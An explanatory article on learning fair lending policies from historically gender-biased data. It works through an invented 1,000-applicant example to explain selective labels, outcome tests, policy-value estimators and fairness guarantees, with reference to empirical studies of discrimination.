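# Fair decision policies learned from discriminatory historical data, with gender and lending as the main case

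## Learning a lending rule from past decisions

Fair policy learning is a branch of machine learning and statistics that deals with decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a place on a training course. A program learns a new decision rule from an organisation's records of its past decisions and their outcomes. The program's designers require the new rule to treat groups fairly, and they must define in advance what that means. But the past decisions may have been discriminatory. A bank that turned away creditworthy women for years has records in which women seldom get loans. It also has very little evidence about whether the women it refused would have repaid, because they never received the loans.

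Most research on fairness in machine learning has concerned predictions, such as whether a credit score makes more mistakes about women than about men, rather than decisions. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, proposed a general framework for learning fair decision rules from records that a discriminatory rule may have produced. They warn of a tool that Amazon used between 2014 and 2017 to screen job applicants, which gave women a lower chance of a job than men with otherwise equal applications. Lending is a convenient case to study because the decision is a yes or no and the result is measured in money. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids lenders to discriminate by gender.

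### Records, policies and outcomes

A lender's file on a past applicant can be reduced to four entries. Frauen and colleagues write X for the applicant's features, such as income and credit history, and S for the sensitive attribute, here gender. A is the decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and Y is the outcome that followed, such as the lender's profit. A collection of these files is called logged data.

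Real files contain more than this. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations, requires the company to keep the inputs to each application, the model's prediction, how the company used it, the decision and the price offered. The company must also keep the history of default and delinquency for loans that it approved and the applicant accepted, since no such history exists for other applications.

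A policy, or rule, is a function that takes an applicant's features X and gender S and returns a probability of approval, π(X, S). Many rules return only 0 or 1, like a bank's cut-off on a credit score. Others return values in between, and a rule that returns 0.2 for a group of applicants approves about one in five of them. The historical policy is the one that produced the recorded decisions, and it need not have been written down. If loan officers approved 20% of the applicants with a certain income and gender, the historical policy is 0.2 for those applicants, whether the officers disagreed with one another, changed their minds over time or reacted to something in the interview that was never recorded. Off-policy learning means learning a new policy from data that a different policy produced.

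To compare policies, a learner needs to know what would happen under decisions that nobody took. Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome that would follow if the lender approved a given applicant, and Y(0) the outcome if it refused her. Every applicant has both, but the recorded Y can only be the one that matches the decision. The value of a policy is then

V(π) = E[π·Y(1) + (1−π)·Y(0)],

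where E stands for the average over all applicants and π is short for π(X, S). The expression in brackets is one applicant's expected outcome. If a loan to her would bring the lender 10 and a refusal nothing, and the policy approves her with probability 0.2, she contributes 2. V(π) is therefore the average outcome if π decided every case. The formula leaves open whose outcome Y is. Frauen and colleagues take the lender's profit in their lending example; the borrower's gain would do as well, and may rank the policies differently.

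### A lender with 1,000 applicants

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender whose files record only each applicant's gender and whether their income is low or high.

| Group | Applicants | Past approval rate | Would repay | Lender's expected gain per loan | Borrower's expected gain per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income women | 300 | 20% | 85% | 2.5 | 4 |
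| High-income women | 100 | 60% | 95% | 7.5 | 8 |
| Low-income men | 200 | 50% | 75% | −2.5 | 0 |
| High-income men | 400 | 90% | 90% | 5 | 6 |

The lender gains 10 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 40 on a default. The borrower gains 10 by repaying and loses 30 by defaulting. Both get zero if the lender refuses the loan. The last two columns follow from these payoffs. For example, a loan to a low-income woman is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5 to the lender and 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 30 = 4 to her.

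Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model lending in much the same way, with one pair of payoffs for the bank and another for the borrower. In one of their simulations on US credit scores from 2003, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, the same ratio as in the table. The borrower's payoff is the change in her credit score, which rises by 75 points if she repays and drops by 150 if she defaults. They too assume that a refusal has no effect, though they note that a denied application may lower a score a little.

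The historical policy approved 60 low-income women, 60 high-income women, 100 low-income men and 360 high-income men, or 30% of the women and 77% of the men. Income explains only part of this gap. Three quarters of the women have low incomes, compared with a third of the men, but the lender approved men more often than women at both income levels, even though the women were lower-risk. Total profit was 150 + 450 − 250 + 1,800 = 2,150. The profit per applicant, 2.15, is V(π) for the historical policy when Y is the lender's profit.

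### Copying the old decisions

The simplest thing a program can do with these records is learn to predict the past decisions. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat this as a distinct form of automation, in which software replicates the informal judgements people made before. They distinguish it from automation in which a computer derives rules by finding out what predicts an outcome, such as repayment.

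A program that copied the invented lender perfectly would approve 20% of low-income women, 60% of high-income women and so on down the table. Women's approval rate would stay at 30%, men's at 77% and profit at 2.15. Training the program to copy the lender does nothing to correct the discrimination, because the training uses no data on who repaid and counts any departure from the lender's past decisions as an error.

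A program that copies a lender's past decisions can treat women worse than the lender did if it must give a yes or no answer. The old lender approved 60 of the 300 low-income women. A program built to match the past decisions as often as possible refuses all 300, because refusal matches the decision for 80% of them. It approves everyone with a high income. Women's approval rate then falls to 25%, while men's is 67% or 100%, depending on how the program breaks the tie for low-income men.

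The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the lender Earnest had designed a model for new student loans, in part or in whole, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override its models' recommendations on both approval and price. The company had no written policy for these exceptions, and some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results. Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million to settle. The disparities at issue concerned race and immigration status, but the same mechanism could also produce disparities by gender.

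### Predicting repayment and choosing a policy

A second kind of learner estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. Suppose for the moment that it gets the "would repay" column exactly right. The lender still needs a cut-off for approving loans, which it can calculate from its payoffs. With a gain of 10 from a repaid loan and a loss of 40 from a default, a loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 40/(10 + 40), or 80%. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) use the same construction in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* and note that a cut-off at break-even is the most profitable policy possible when the true chances are known.

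For the applicants in the table, this policy refuses low-income men and approves everyone else. Profit rises from 2.15 to 3.50 per applicant. All the women get loans, including the 240 with low incomes whom the old lender turned away, as do 67% of the men. Borrowers' average gain also rises, from 2.88 per applicant under the historical policy to 4.40. The refused men lose nothing on average, because the gains of those who would have repaid exactly equal the losses of those who would have defaulted. However, three in four of them would have repaid and been better off with a loan.

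Learning from outcomes can undo discrimination that copying past decisions would preserve. How much it undoes depends on the payoffs, which can change the policy greatly even when repayment rates stay the same. If the lender's loss on a default rises from 40 to 60, the break-even repayment rate rises to 86%, just above the 85% rate for low-income women. The most profitable policy then approves 25% of women and 67% of men. That is a lower rate for women than under the historical policy, even though the lender knows every repayment rate and applies one cut-off to everybody. Outcome data can correct a lender that underrated women or disliked lending to them, but it doesn't change the fact that more of the women have low incomes, or whatever caused that. With a loss of 100, which matches the ten-to-one ratio that Liu and colleagues also tried, only high-income women would qualify.

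The third approach learns the policy directly, by searching among possible rules for the one with the highest estimated V(π). In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) contrast this with standard classification, which they describe as aiming to replicate historical patterns. That description fits a program trained on past decisions better than one trained on repayment, whose decisions can differ greatly from the old lender's.

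With four groups there are only 16 yes-or-no rules, and calculating V(π) for each gives the same best rule as before, at 3.50. Predicting repayment and choosing a rule directly lead to the same result here because the predictions are perfect. When they are not, it matters where the errors fall. If the program estimates low-income men's repayment rate at 60% instead of 75%, the lender loses nothing, since it refuses them either way. If it estimates low-income women's rate at 79% instead of 85%, the error is much smaller, but the lender refuses 300 profitable customers and forgoes 750. Training a program only for accurate predictions gives no extra weight to the second error, while training it to maximize V(π) does.

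A designer who searches over policies can also impose a fairness requirement by ruling out the policies that fail it and looking for the best of the rest. She may well need to, because the policy with the highest value can treat groups very differently. Bearth and colleagues give the example of an employment office that assigns people to either computer courses or vocational training. If women benefit more from vocational training and men from computer courses, the rule with the best expected results assigns all women to the training and all men to the courses. The most profitable policy for the invented lender similarly accepts women with low incomes and refuses men with low incomes, and its profit of 3.50 doesn't determine whether that is acceptable.

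### The repayment column that no lender has

All these calculations assume the lender can see the whole "would repay" column, but a real lender sees repayment only for the loans it made. The invented lender would have results for 580 applicants and none for the other 420. It would know Y(0) for everyone, because a refusal earns it nothing, but it wouldn't know Y(1) for the applicants it refused. Among low-income women, it would have seen 60 loans, about 51 of them repaid, and would have no repayment data for the other 240.

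Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If the officers picked the 60 women more or less at random, 51 out of 60 is a good guide to the other 240. If they picked the women with the steadiest jobs, the figure is probably too high for the rest. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) formally distinguishes P(Y | X), the chance of an outcome among all people with features X, from P(Y | X, D=1), the chance among those whom the earlier decision-maker let through. The first is the quantity of interest, but a model trained on the observed outcomes estimates the second. The gap is harder to close when the earlier decisions depended on information missing from the data, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes as common where humans made the decisions. Ordinary testing won't expose the gap because,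 as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, a benchmark on the available data measures a model's error only among the people whom past decisions let through.

Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank that breaks even when 70% of its loans are repaid, with applicants drawn from real distributions of US credit scores. The bank first lent only to applicants above a starting score, fitted a standard statistical model of repayment to those loans, and then approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeded 70%. When the starting score was 650 or higher, the resulting decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. Lower starting scores could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

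Choosing a policy by its value makes clear that the lender has to estimate the result of the new policy across all 1,000 applicants, including the 420 whom the old policy refused. V(π) still depends on Y(1), which is missing for those 420.

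## How gender discrimination enters lending records

Past discrimination can get into a lender's files in four ways. The lender may have approved women by a stricter standard than men, which would distort the decisions A. The features X, such as income and length of credit history, may reflect unequal treatment by employers and other lenders. Women who did get loans may have had worse terms, which would distort the outcomes Y because terms affect how a loan turns out. Finally, the repayment result Y(1) is missing for every applicant the lender refused.

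### A stricter standard for approval

Experiments give the clearest evidence on whether lenders hold women to a stricter standard, because researchers control who requests which loan. For *Bad Taste* (2020), Montoya, Parrado and colleagues recruited 404 young Chileans, 58% of them women. The men and women had similar incomes, debts, jobs and credit histories. The researchers gave each participant four loan requests, with random amounts and repayment periods, to email to randomly chosen loan officers at nine banks. Participants used standard texts and could not negotiate. Officers approved 31% of the requests. Women's approval rate was 6.4 percentage points (18.3%) lower than men's, which is about the gap in approval rates between borrowers in the fourth and seventh income deciles.

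The researchers had surveyed the officers beforehand about their male and female clients. Officers who showed no preference for men approved women and men at similar rates, but among those who preferred men, women's approval rate was 54% lower. Half of the officers also received official statistics showing that women repay more reliably. Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2026) report in the published version of *Bad Taste* that the biased officers changed their beliefs but discriminated as much as before. This suggests that they were acting on a preference rather than a mistaken belief about risk.

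The experiment has weaknesses. The men and women were different people, so the banks may have seen differences that the researchers missed. Some participants joined because they wanted to campaign against gender discrimination. Participants also left 19% of the requests unsent, although the estimated gap stayed between 5.7 and 7.9 points after adjusting for this.

Chile's official records show a different result. Montoya and colleagues examined the banking regulator's data on instalment loans from 2013 to 2016 and found practically no gender gap in approvals after adjusting for income, debt history, credit score and other features. Among applicants new to the bank, one of their methods showed a small advantage for women. Both results could be right. The women who applied in those years may have been stronger candidates than the men in ways the data don't record, perhaps because women who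 expected a refusal didn't apply. Anyone who checked only the official records would have missed the stricter standard found in the experiment.

In *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and De Haas (2021) asked 334 employees of a large Turkish bank to judge real small-business applications from the bank's past. They changed the applicant's gender on the same file, so they were not comparing different people. The employees rejected almost 40% of the applications, whether the applicant appeared as a man or a woman. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.5 percentage points fewer rejections for women to 4.0 more, which excludes a gap as large as the Chilean one. However, the employees knew it was an exercise and that no customer was waiting for the money. They did attach worse conditions when they approved women, which a comparison of rejection rates cannot detect.

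Companies are also testing language models for credit recommendations, and researchers can audit them in a similar way. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models about job candidates, loan applicants and emergency patients, varying only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Their main test concerned race, and they caution that smaller effects remain possible. When the models ranked several candidates, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference did.

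*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older models and did find gender effects. In a hiring task, five of the seven favoured women by about 3 to 5 percentage points, mostly without citing gender in their stated reasoning. In a lending task with 2,500 synthetic applications, adding a sentence that gave the applicant a minority religion raised one model's approval rate by 3.7 points. A lender using such a model would build up records with a different bias from those of the Chilean loan officers. All these tests hold the rest of the file fixed, so they cannot detect discrimination that has already affected an applicant's income or credit history.

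### What approval and repayment rates can prove

Most lenders' records contain no experimental data, so auditors must rely on the approvals and repayments on file. A gap in approval rates does not prove that a lender used different standards, since the invented lender applied a single cut-off at 86% and still had a gap.

To test for discrimination, analysts usually compare men and women with similar credit scores, incomes and savings. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) points out that they generally assume they have all the relevant features. If the loan officers also considered something missing from the data, such as an applicant's job prospects, the remaining gap may have nothing to do with gender.

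Adjusting for the wrong feature can also hide discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which a lender refuses to lend in certain neighbourhoods to exclude a racial group. Comparing applicants from the same neighbourhood would show no racial gap.

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which looks at results instead. If a lender demands more of women than of men, the women it approves should repay more often than the men. This test can also mislead. The table applies both comparisons to the 1,000 invented applicants under four policies.

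| Policy | Women approved | Men approved | Approved women who repay | Approved men who repay | Actual standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical policy | 30% | 77% | 90% | 87% | Stricter for women |
| One cut-off at 80% | 100% | 67% | 88% | 90% | Same for both |
| One cut-off at 86% | 25% | 67% | 95% | 90% | Same for both |
| Historical policy, but no loans to low-income men | 30% | 60% | 90% | 90% | Stricter for women |

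Under the historical policy, approval rates and repayment rates both correctly indicate a stricter standard for women. If men and women face the same 80% cut-off, approved men repay slightly more often than approved women, so the outcome test wrongly indicates bias against men. If the shared cut-off is 86%, women are approved less often than men, and approved women repay more often than approved men. An auditor would probably call that discrimination, even though the lender applies the same cut-off to everyone.

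The bottom row shows that a lender can discriminate against women even when approved men and women default at the same rate. In this case, the lender has stopped lending to low-income men and changed nothing else, and 10% of approved borrowers of each gender default. It still refuses 280 of the 400 women, all of whom have at least an 85% chance of repaying, although it needs only an 80% chance to break even. The default rates match because the approved women are an even mix of those with an 85% chance of repaying and those with a 95% chance, which averages to the 90% chance that every approved man has.

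*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains that average repayment rates for women and men can differ without discrimination if the two groups have different distributions of risk. The averages include many safe borrowers whom the lender would have approved under almost any standard. An outcome test should instead compare marginal borrowers, those who only just qualified for a loan. If the lender applies the same cut-off to women and men, marginal borrowers of both genders should be equally likely to repay.

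*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) isolates marginal borrowers, those who only just qualify for a loan, at a British lender that charged interest rates of about 600%. The lender assigned first-time applicants to examiners by rotation, which was close to random, and some examiners were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient examiner lends to 70 of every 100 women and a strict one to 60. Since the two see similar applicants, the difference in their profits per 100 women comes from the ten whom only the lenient examiner would approve. Dividing that difference by ten gives the average profit on a marginal woman. The method assumes that the lenient examiner would approve everyone whom the strict one approves, and that examiners affect profits only through the decision to lend.

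Dobbie and colleagues studied 45,507 applicants and 254 examiners and found that marginal women brought in £10 less profit than marginal men. The standard error was £128, so the data are compatible with a gap of about £250 in either direction, which is large relative to the average profit of £334 on a marginal loan. The study therefore found no evidence of gender bias but could have missed a moderate bias. Comparing average borrowers instead of marginal ones would have wrongly suggested bias against women.

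Even a perfect test of marginal borrowers would miss discrimination by a lender that used gender as an accurate predictor of profit, because that lender would earn the same on marginal women and marginal men. The Chilean experiment could detect this practice whatever the officers' reasons, because it compared how they treated men and women with similar finances.

### Incomes and credit histories

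A lender that applies the same standard to everyone can still hold very different records for women and men. In Chile, women with university degrees earn on average 65% of what similarly educated men earn, according to OECD figures cited by Montoya and colleagues. Even if a lender records these incomes correctly, its data will reflect any discrimination that contributed to the gap.

Credit histories can differ even within a household. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. The New York State Department of Financial Services examined decisions by Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, on nearly 400,000 New York applicants (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). The department used regression analysis to compare applicants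 while holding other features constant. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and it found no unlawful discrimination.

In the couples who complained, the two spouses typically had different credit scores. Sometimes only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. A lender may also count a card's history less for a spouse who is an authorized user than for the account holder. A wife who has spent twenty years helping to pay a mortgage in her husband's name may therefore have a credit record like that of someone who has never managed a large debt.

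The regression could have detected a bank that treated a woman worse than a man with the same credit file, but it could not determine whether discrimination had affected the files, since it took the credit characteristics as given. The New York State Department of Financial Services did not treat its finding as proof that credit was equally available. It noted that women typically needed a man to co-sign their loans before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s. It also warned that income, assets and credit history, though lawful to consider, often reflect past discrimination, and that lenders use data with this "legacy bias" to develop and test new models.

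Features shaped by discrimination, such as income, complicate learning a new policy because they may be both accurate and unfair. A low income can make a loan harder to repay even if the applicant's employer underpaid her because she is a woman. The lender's file contains her salary but not what she would have earned without discrimination. Whether a learner should correct such features or use them as recorded is a separate problem.

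### Worse terms and the outcomes that follow

Alesina, Lotti and Mistrulli (2009), in *Do Women Pay More for Credit?*, found that Italian women paid more for credit even though they did not appear to be riskier borrowers. The study covered 1.2 million overdraft loans to nearly 150,000 very small firms from 2004 to 2006. Women paid about 0.29 percentage points more interest than men in the same industry and province, when the average rate was around 9%. The difference was still close to 0.20 points after the researchers also adjusted for age, total debt and past insolvency. It hardly changed when they compared customers of the same bank, so women's choice of bank does not explain it. But the banks may have known about risks that the data left out.

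The gap may be larger in Chilean consumer lending. Montoya and Undurraga (2020), in *Discriminacion de genero en el mercado de creditos de consumo*, report that women there paid interest rates about 15% higher than men's on average (not 15 percentage points higher), despite a better repayment record. The average is unadjusted, and women asked for smaller loans, which may account for part of the difference.

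Such terms can change the recorded outcome in either direction. Suppose the invented lender charges low-income women more, so that it gains 12 instead of 10 on each repaid loan and the borrower gains 8 instead of 10. If 85% still repay, the lender's expected gain per loan rises from 2.5 to 4.2, and the borrower's falls from 4 to 2.3. Lending to these women then looks more profitable than it would on equal terms. But if the higher payments push the repayment rate down to 80%, the lender's expected gain is only 1.6 and the borrower's is 0.4. The women then look like worse risks, although the lender's own terms caused the extra defaults. In both cases, the recorded Y reflects the terms the woman received, and the file has no outcome for her on a man's terms.

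Guarantors, who must repay the loan if the borrower fails to, create a similar difficulty. In the Turkish experiment, bank employees who approved an application could make the loan conditional on a guarantor. Brock and De Haas found that employees required one over 6 percentage points more often when the applicant was presented as a woman, an increase of 26%. The gap was 15 points in male-dominated industries. The overall gap was also concentrated among applications that had led to real loans that were fully repaid, so the employees were not simply protecting the bank from bad risks.

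A guarantor has a reason to watch the borrower and press her to pay. A bank that demands guarantors mainly from women may therefore record fewer defaults among women than it would without this requirement. Predictions based on those records could overestimate how often women would repay without a guarantor. A woman who couldn't find a guarantor would get no loan, even if the bank had recorded her application as approved in principle.

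Whether lending decisions appear biased also depends on the outcome used to judge them. The British lender paid its examiners bonuses that depended partly on defaults in the first few months, while most of its long-run profit came from customers who borrowed again. Dobbie and colleagues found no bias against any of the groups they studied when they measured early defaults. When they measured long-run profit instead, marginal immigrant applicants were worth £570 more than marginal native-born applicants, which means that examiners had held immigrants to too strict a standard. Women and men differed little on either measure. But a program trained only on early defaults would have had no basis for correcting the bias against immigrants.

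### Women whose outcomes are missing

A lender has no repayment results for applicants it refused, so its records have larger gaps for the group it refused more often. The invented lender lacks these results for 70% of its female applicants and 23% of its male applicants. Its estimates for women are therefore less certain, and the missing results are the ones that could show its standard was too strict.

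Sometimes features are missing too. Examiners at the British lender asked about earnings and employment only when they expected to approve the application, so this information is missing for many of the people they refused. About 12% of the approved applicants never took up the loan, so the lender has no repayment result for them either.

The Italian data contain no applications or refusals. Women owned more than a quarter of Italy's very small firms but only 18% of the firms in the data, and Alesina and colleagues suggest that banks may have refused women more often. Fewer women may also have applied. The credit register that supplied much of the data could also explain some of the gap, because it covered only borrowers with loans above €75,000 and women tended to have smaller credit lines. Among the firms in the data, 1.1% of those owned by women had a bad credit history, compared with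 1.3% of those owned by men. Without records of refused applications, the researchers could not tell whether women were safer borrowers or banks had turned away all but the safest of them.

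## Estimating a new rule's results from the old rule's data

The invented lender has repayment results for 580 loans and wants to know how a rule that lends to different people would do. Statisticians have three standard ways to estimate this, and Frauen and colleagues' framework can use any of them. All three use the loans the lender made to estimate how the loans it refused would have turned out, so their estimates are unreliable when approved applicants are a poor guide to refused ones.

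### Three estimators of policy value

This lender's most profitable rule approves everyone except low-income men and earns 3.50 per applicant. The lender can't see that figure and has to estimate it from its files.

Outcome regression predicts the result of each decision for each kind of applicant. Write μ₁(X, S) for the average outcome among approved applicants with features X and gender S, and μ₀(X, S) for the average among refused ones. The estimate of V(π) is the average, over all applicants, of

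π·μ₁(X, S) + (1−π)·μ₀(X, S).

Here μ₀ is zero, because a refusal earns the lender nothing. The 60 loans to low-income women, 51 of them repaid, earned the lender 150, or 2.5 each. Loans to high-income women earned 7.5 each and loans to high-income men 5. Multiplying each average by the number of applicants in that group the new rule would approve gives 300 × 2.5 + 100 × 7.5 + 400 × 5 = 3,500, or 3.50 per applicant. Simple averages are enough here because there are only four kinds of applicant. When files record dozens of features, hardly any two match, so the lender has to fit a statistical model, and the model's errors carry over directly into the estimate.

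Inverse propensity weighting needs the propensity e(X, S), the probability that the old policy approved such an applicant, but no model of repayment. Each record gets a weight w, which is the new rule's probability of making the recorded decision divided by the old policy's. This is π/e for an approved applicant and (1−π)/(1−e) for a refused one. The estimate is the average of w·Y. The old lender approved one in five low-income women, so each of their loans has a weight of 5 and stands for five applicants. Loans to high-income women have a weight of 1/0.6 and loans to high-income men 1/0.9. Loans to low-income men have a weight of zero because the new rule would refuse them. The total is 5 × 150 + 450/0.6 + 1,800/0.9, which is again 3,500.

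Weighting becomes unreliable when approvals were rare. If one low-income woman had defaulted instead of repaying, the lender would have made 50 less on her loan, and the estimate would drop by 0.25 per applicant. If the old lender had approved only three of the 300, each loan would have a weight of 100. One extra default would then lower the estimate by 5, which is more than the policy's whole value.

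The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression and uses the weights to correct its errors. It averages

π·μ₁(X, S) + (1−π)·μ₀(X, S) + w·(Y − μ_A(X, S)),

where μ_A is the predicted outcome for the decision that the applicant actually received. Suppose a badly fitted model puts low-income women's repayment rate at 79%, which implies a loss of 0.5 per loan. Regression alone then values lending to the 300 women at −150 instead of 750. But their 60 actual loans earned 3 more each than the model predicted, and with a weight of 5 the correction is 60 × 3 × 5 = 900, which brings the total back to 750.

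Now suppose the model is right, but the lender wrongly believes that it approved 30% of these women. Weighting alone gives 500. The doubly robust estimate is still 750, because the prediction errors average zero whatever their weight. If the lender makes both mistakes, the estimate is 450, so the method protects against either mistake alone, but not against both.

Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, use the doubly robust estimator for both the overall value of a policy and its value for each group, because a learner needs both to limit the gap between groups. They warn that regression alone can be badly biased when the new policy differs greatly from the old one, as a lender trying to undo past discrimination would want it to.

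### What has to be true of the records

The estimators share three assumptions. The first, consistency, means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the recorded decision, or Y = Y(A). This requires "approval" to mean the same thing for every applicant. If a woman had to find a guarantor, for example, her file doesn't contain her Y(1) for a loan without one.

Overlap means that the old policy sometimes approved and sometimes refused every kind of applicant, so that 0 < e(X, S) < 1. A lender only needs e(X, S) > 0 for the kinds of applicants the new rule might approve, because refusals earn nothing.

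The last assumption is that nothing unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome among applicants with the same X and S. It still holds if a loan officer's mood or the weather affected decisions, as long as neither affected repayment.

Frauen and colleagues define the estimators in terms of both X and S, but they state overlap and the last assumption in terms of X alone. This matters when the records are discriminatory. A lender that approved some low-income men and no low-income women would satisfy overlap for low incomes, yet have no data on the women. And if gender affected both approvals and repayment, approved and refused applicants with the same income would include different proportions of men and women. Frauen and Feuerriegel are clearer about this in *Fair policy learning from observational data*, their slides on the same project, where they warn that removing the sensitive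 attribute from the data biases the estimates.

### Dropping gender from the data

A lender that wants to stop discriminating might start by deleting the gender column from its data. If the invented lender did this, its records would show 160 loans to people with low incomes, of which 126 were repaid. That is 78.75%, just under the 80% it needs to break even, so a program trained on these records would refuse everyone with a low income. It would approve only the people with high incomes, who make up 25% of the women and 67% of the men. The discriminatory policy approved a larger share of the women, 30%.

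The cause is the old lender's stricter standard for women. Women are 60% of the low-income applicants but only 37.5% of the low-income borrowers. They repay more often than the men, so the borrowers on file are, on average, riskier than the applicants. The program has no data on gender, but it still refuses 300 creditworthy women because the old lender refused most of them.

A better estimator doesn't help. Without gender, the lender can calculate only one propensity for low-income applicants, 160/500, or 32%, so every loan in the group gets the same weight and the repayment rate stays at 78.75%.

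If the lender keeps the gender column, it can weight each low-income woman's loan by 5 and each low-income man's by 2. The 51 women who repaid then represent 255 applicants, and the 75 men who repaid represent 150. Together they make 405 out of 500, or 81%, which is the group's true repayment rate. Lending to all low-income applicants therefore earns 0.5 per loan, whereas the estimate from the records without gender was a loss of 0.625.

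| Use of gender | Estimated repayment, low income | Resulting rule | Women approved | Men approved | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.75% | High incomes only | 25% | 67% | 2.75 |
| In the estimate only | 81% | Everyone | 100% | 100% | 3.00 |
| In the estimate and the rule | 85% for women, 75% for men | Everyone except low-income men | 100% | 67% | 3.50 |

The middle row is interesting because its rule treats men and women with the same income identically. Gender affects only the calculation that produced the rule. The law may or may not allow a lender to use gender in that calculation.

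Deleting the gender column would do no harm if the old lender had treated men and women with the same income alike, or if those men and women had repaid at the same rate. A lender cannot check either condition after deleting the column.

### Women the lender never approved

Suppose the old lender had refused every low-income woman, so the data had no loans to them to weight. The formula would still produce an estimate for the rule that approves everyone except low-income men, but it would be 2.75 instead of 3.50. The 300 low-income women would contribute zero, as if lending to them earned nothing, and the result would not show that their loan data is missing.

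Regression can still estimate how many low-income women would repay, but only by extrapolating from other applicants. High-income women repay 95% of the time and high-income men 90%, while low-income men repay 75% of the time. A model that gives women the same five-point advantage at every income predicts that 80% of low-income women would repay, which means lending to them would break even. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, instead multiplies the odds of repayment by the same factor at every income. It predicts 86%, a gain of 3.2 per loan. Both models fit the available records perfectly, so the lender can't learn from its files that the true rate is 85%. The doubly robust estimator doesn't help, because it needs loans to these women to correct the regression, and there are none.

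Without such a model, the lender knows only that anywhere from none to all of the 300 women would repay. The value of approving them along with everyone who has a high income therefore lies between −9.25 and 5.75 per applicant, which is too wide a range for the lender to decide whether to lend.

### What the loan officers knew

Overlap isn't enough if the officers picked the 60 low-income women for something the files don't record, such as a steady job, because the other 240 would then repay less often than those 60.

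A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong this hidden selection would have to be to change the decision. Lending to all 300 women breaks even if 240 repay. Since 51 of the approved women did, at least 189 of the 240 refused women, or 79%, would have to repay. The approved women's repayment rate could therefore be six points higher than the refused women's, and lending to all 300 would still be profitable. Somebody who knows how the officers worked can judge whether a larger difference is plausible. The case for approving all low-income applicants, men included, is much more fragile, because just five more defaults than expected among 500 people would eliminate the profit.

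If nobody is willing to make such a judgement, the lender knows only that between 51 and 291 of the 300 women would repay, or 17% to 97%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* narrows ranges of this kind by comparing strict and lenient officers who see similar applicants, as the examiners at the British lender did. Suppose a strict officer approves 20 of every 100 applicants and 19 repay, so the rate for all 100 is between 19% and 99%. A lenient officer approves 90 and 81 repay, which puts the rate between 81% and 91%. Because the officers see similar applicants, the true rate has to lie in both ranges, so it is between 81% and 91%. The lender still doesn't know the exact rate, but it knows the rate is above break-even. If its most lenient officer had approved only 60, of whom 55 repaid, the range would be 55% to 95%, which includes values on both sides of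 break-even.

A single estimate requires a further assumption, for example that the hidden information raises or lowers every officer's approval probability by the same amount. Such assumptions are often too strong, according to the paper, which instead offers a method that minimizes the worst-case error. The researchers tested this method on 10,459 approved home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten officers who relied partly on a hidden variable related to repayment, then withheld the outcomes of the loans these officers refused. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as making no correction. The worst-case method was more accurate, and its advantage grew as the officers relied more on the hidden variable.

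### Guarantees when data are scarce

Even when every assumption holds, a small sample makes the estimates imprecise. With only 60 loans to low-income women, the 95% confidence interval around their repayment rate of 85% runs from about 76% to 94%. The corrected figure of 81% for all low-income applicants has a margin of error of about six points, so a real lender with this many records couldn't be confident that their repayment rate is above the 80% needed to break even. With a hundred times as many records, the margin would be less than a point, which is small enough to tell 81% from 80%. The estimate without gender would also become more precise, but it would still be wrong.

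A policy can also look fair by luck. In 2019 Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, presented an algorithm called RobinHood that limits this risk. ("Offline contextual bandits" is the computer-science name for off-policy learning problems like the lender's.) The user writes a measure of unfairness g, which is zero or less for a fair policy, and chooses a tolerated error probability δ, such as 5%. The algorithm guarantees that

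Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability refers to the chance variation in the data.

RobinHood splits the data in two. It searches one part for a policy that has a high estimated value and seems likely to be fair. It then uses the other part to calculate an upper limit on how unfair that policy could be. If the limit is above zero, RobinHood returns "No Solution Found". The split matters because a program that tries thousands of policies on the same records will find some that look fair only by chance.

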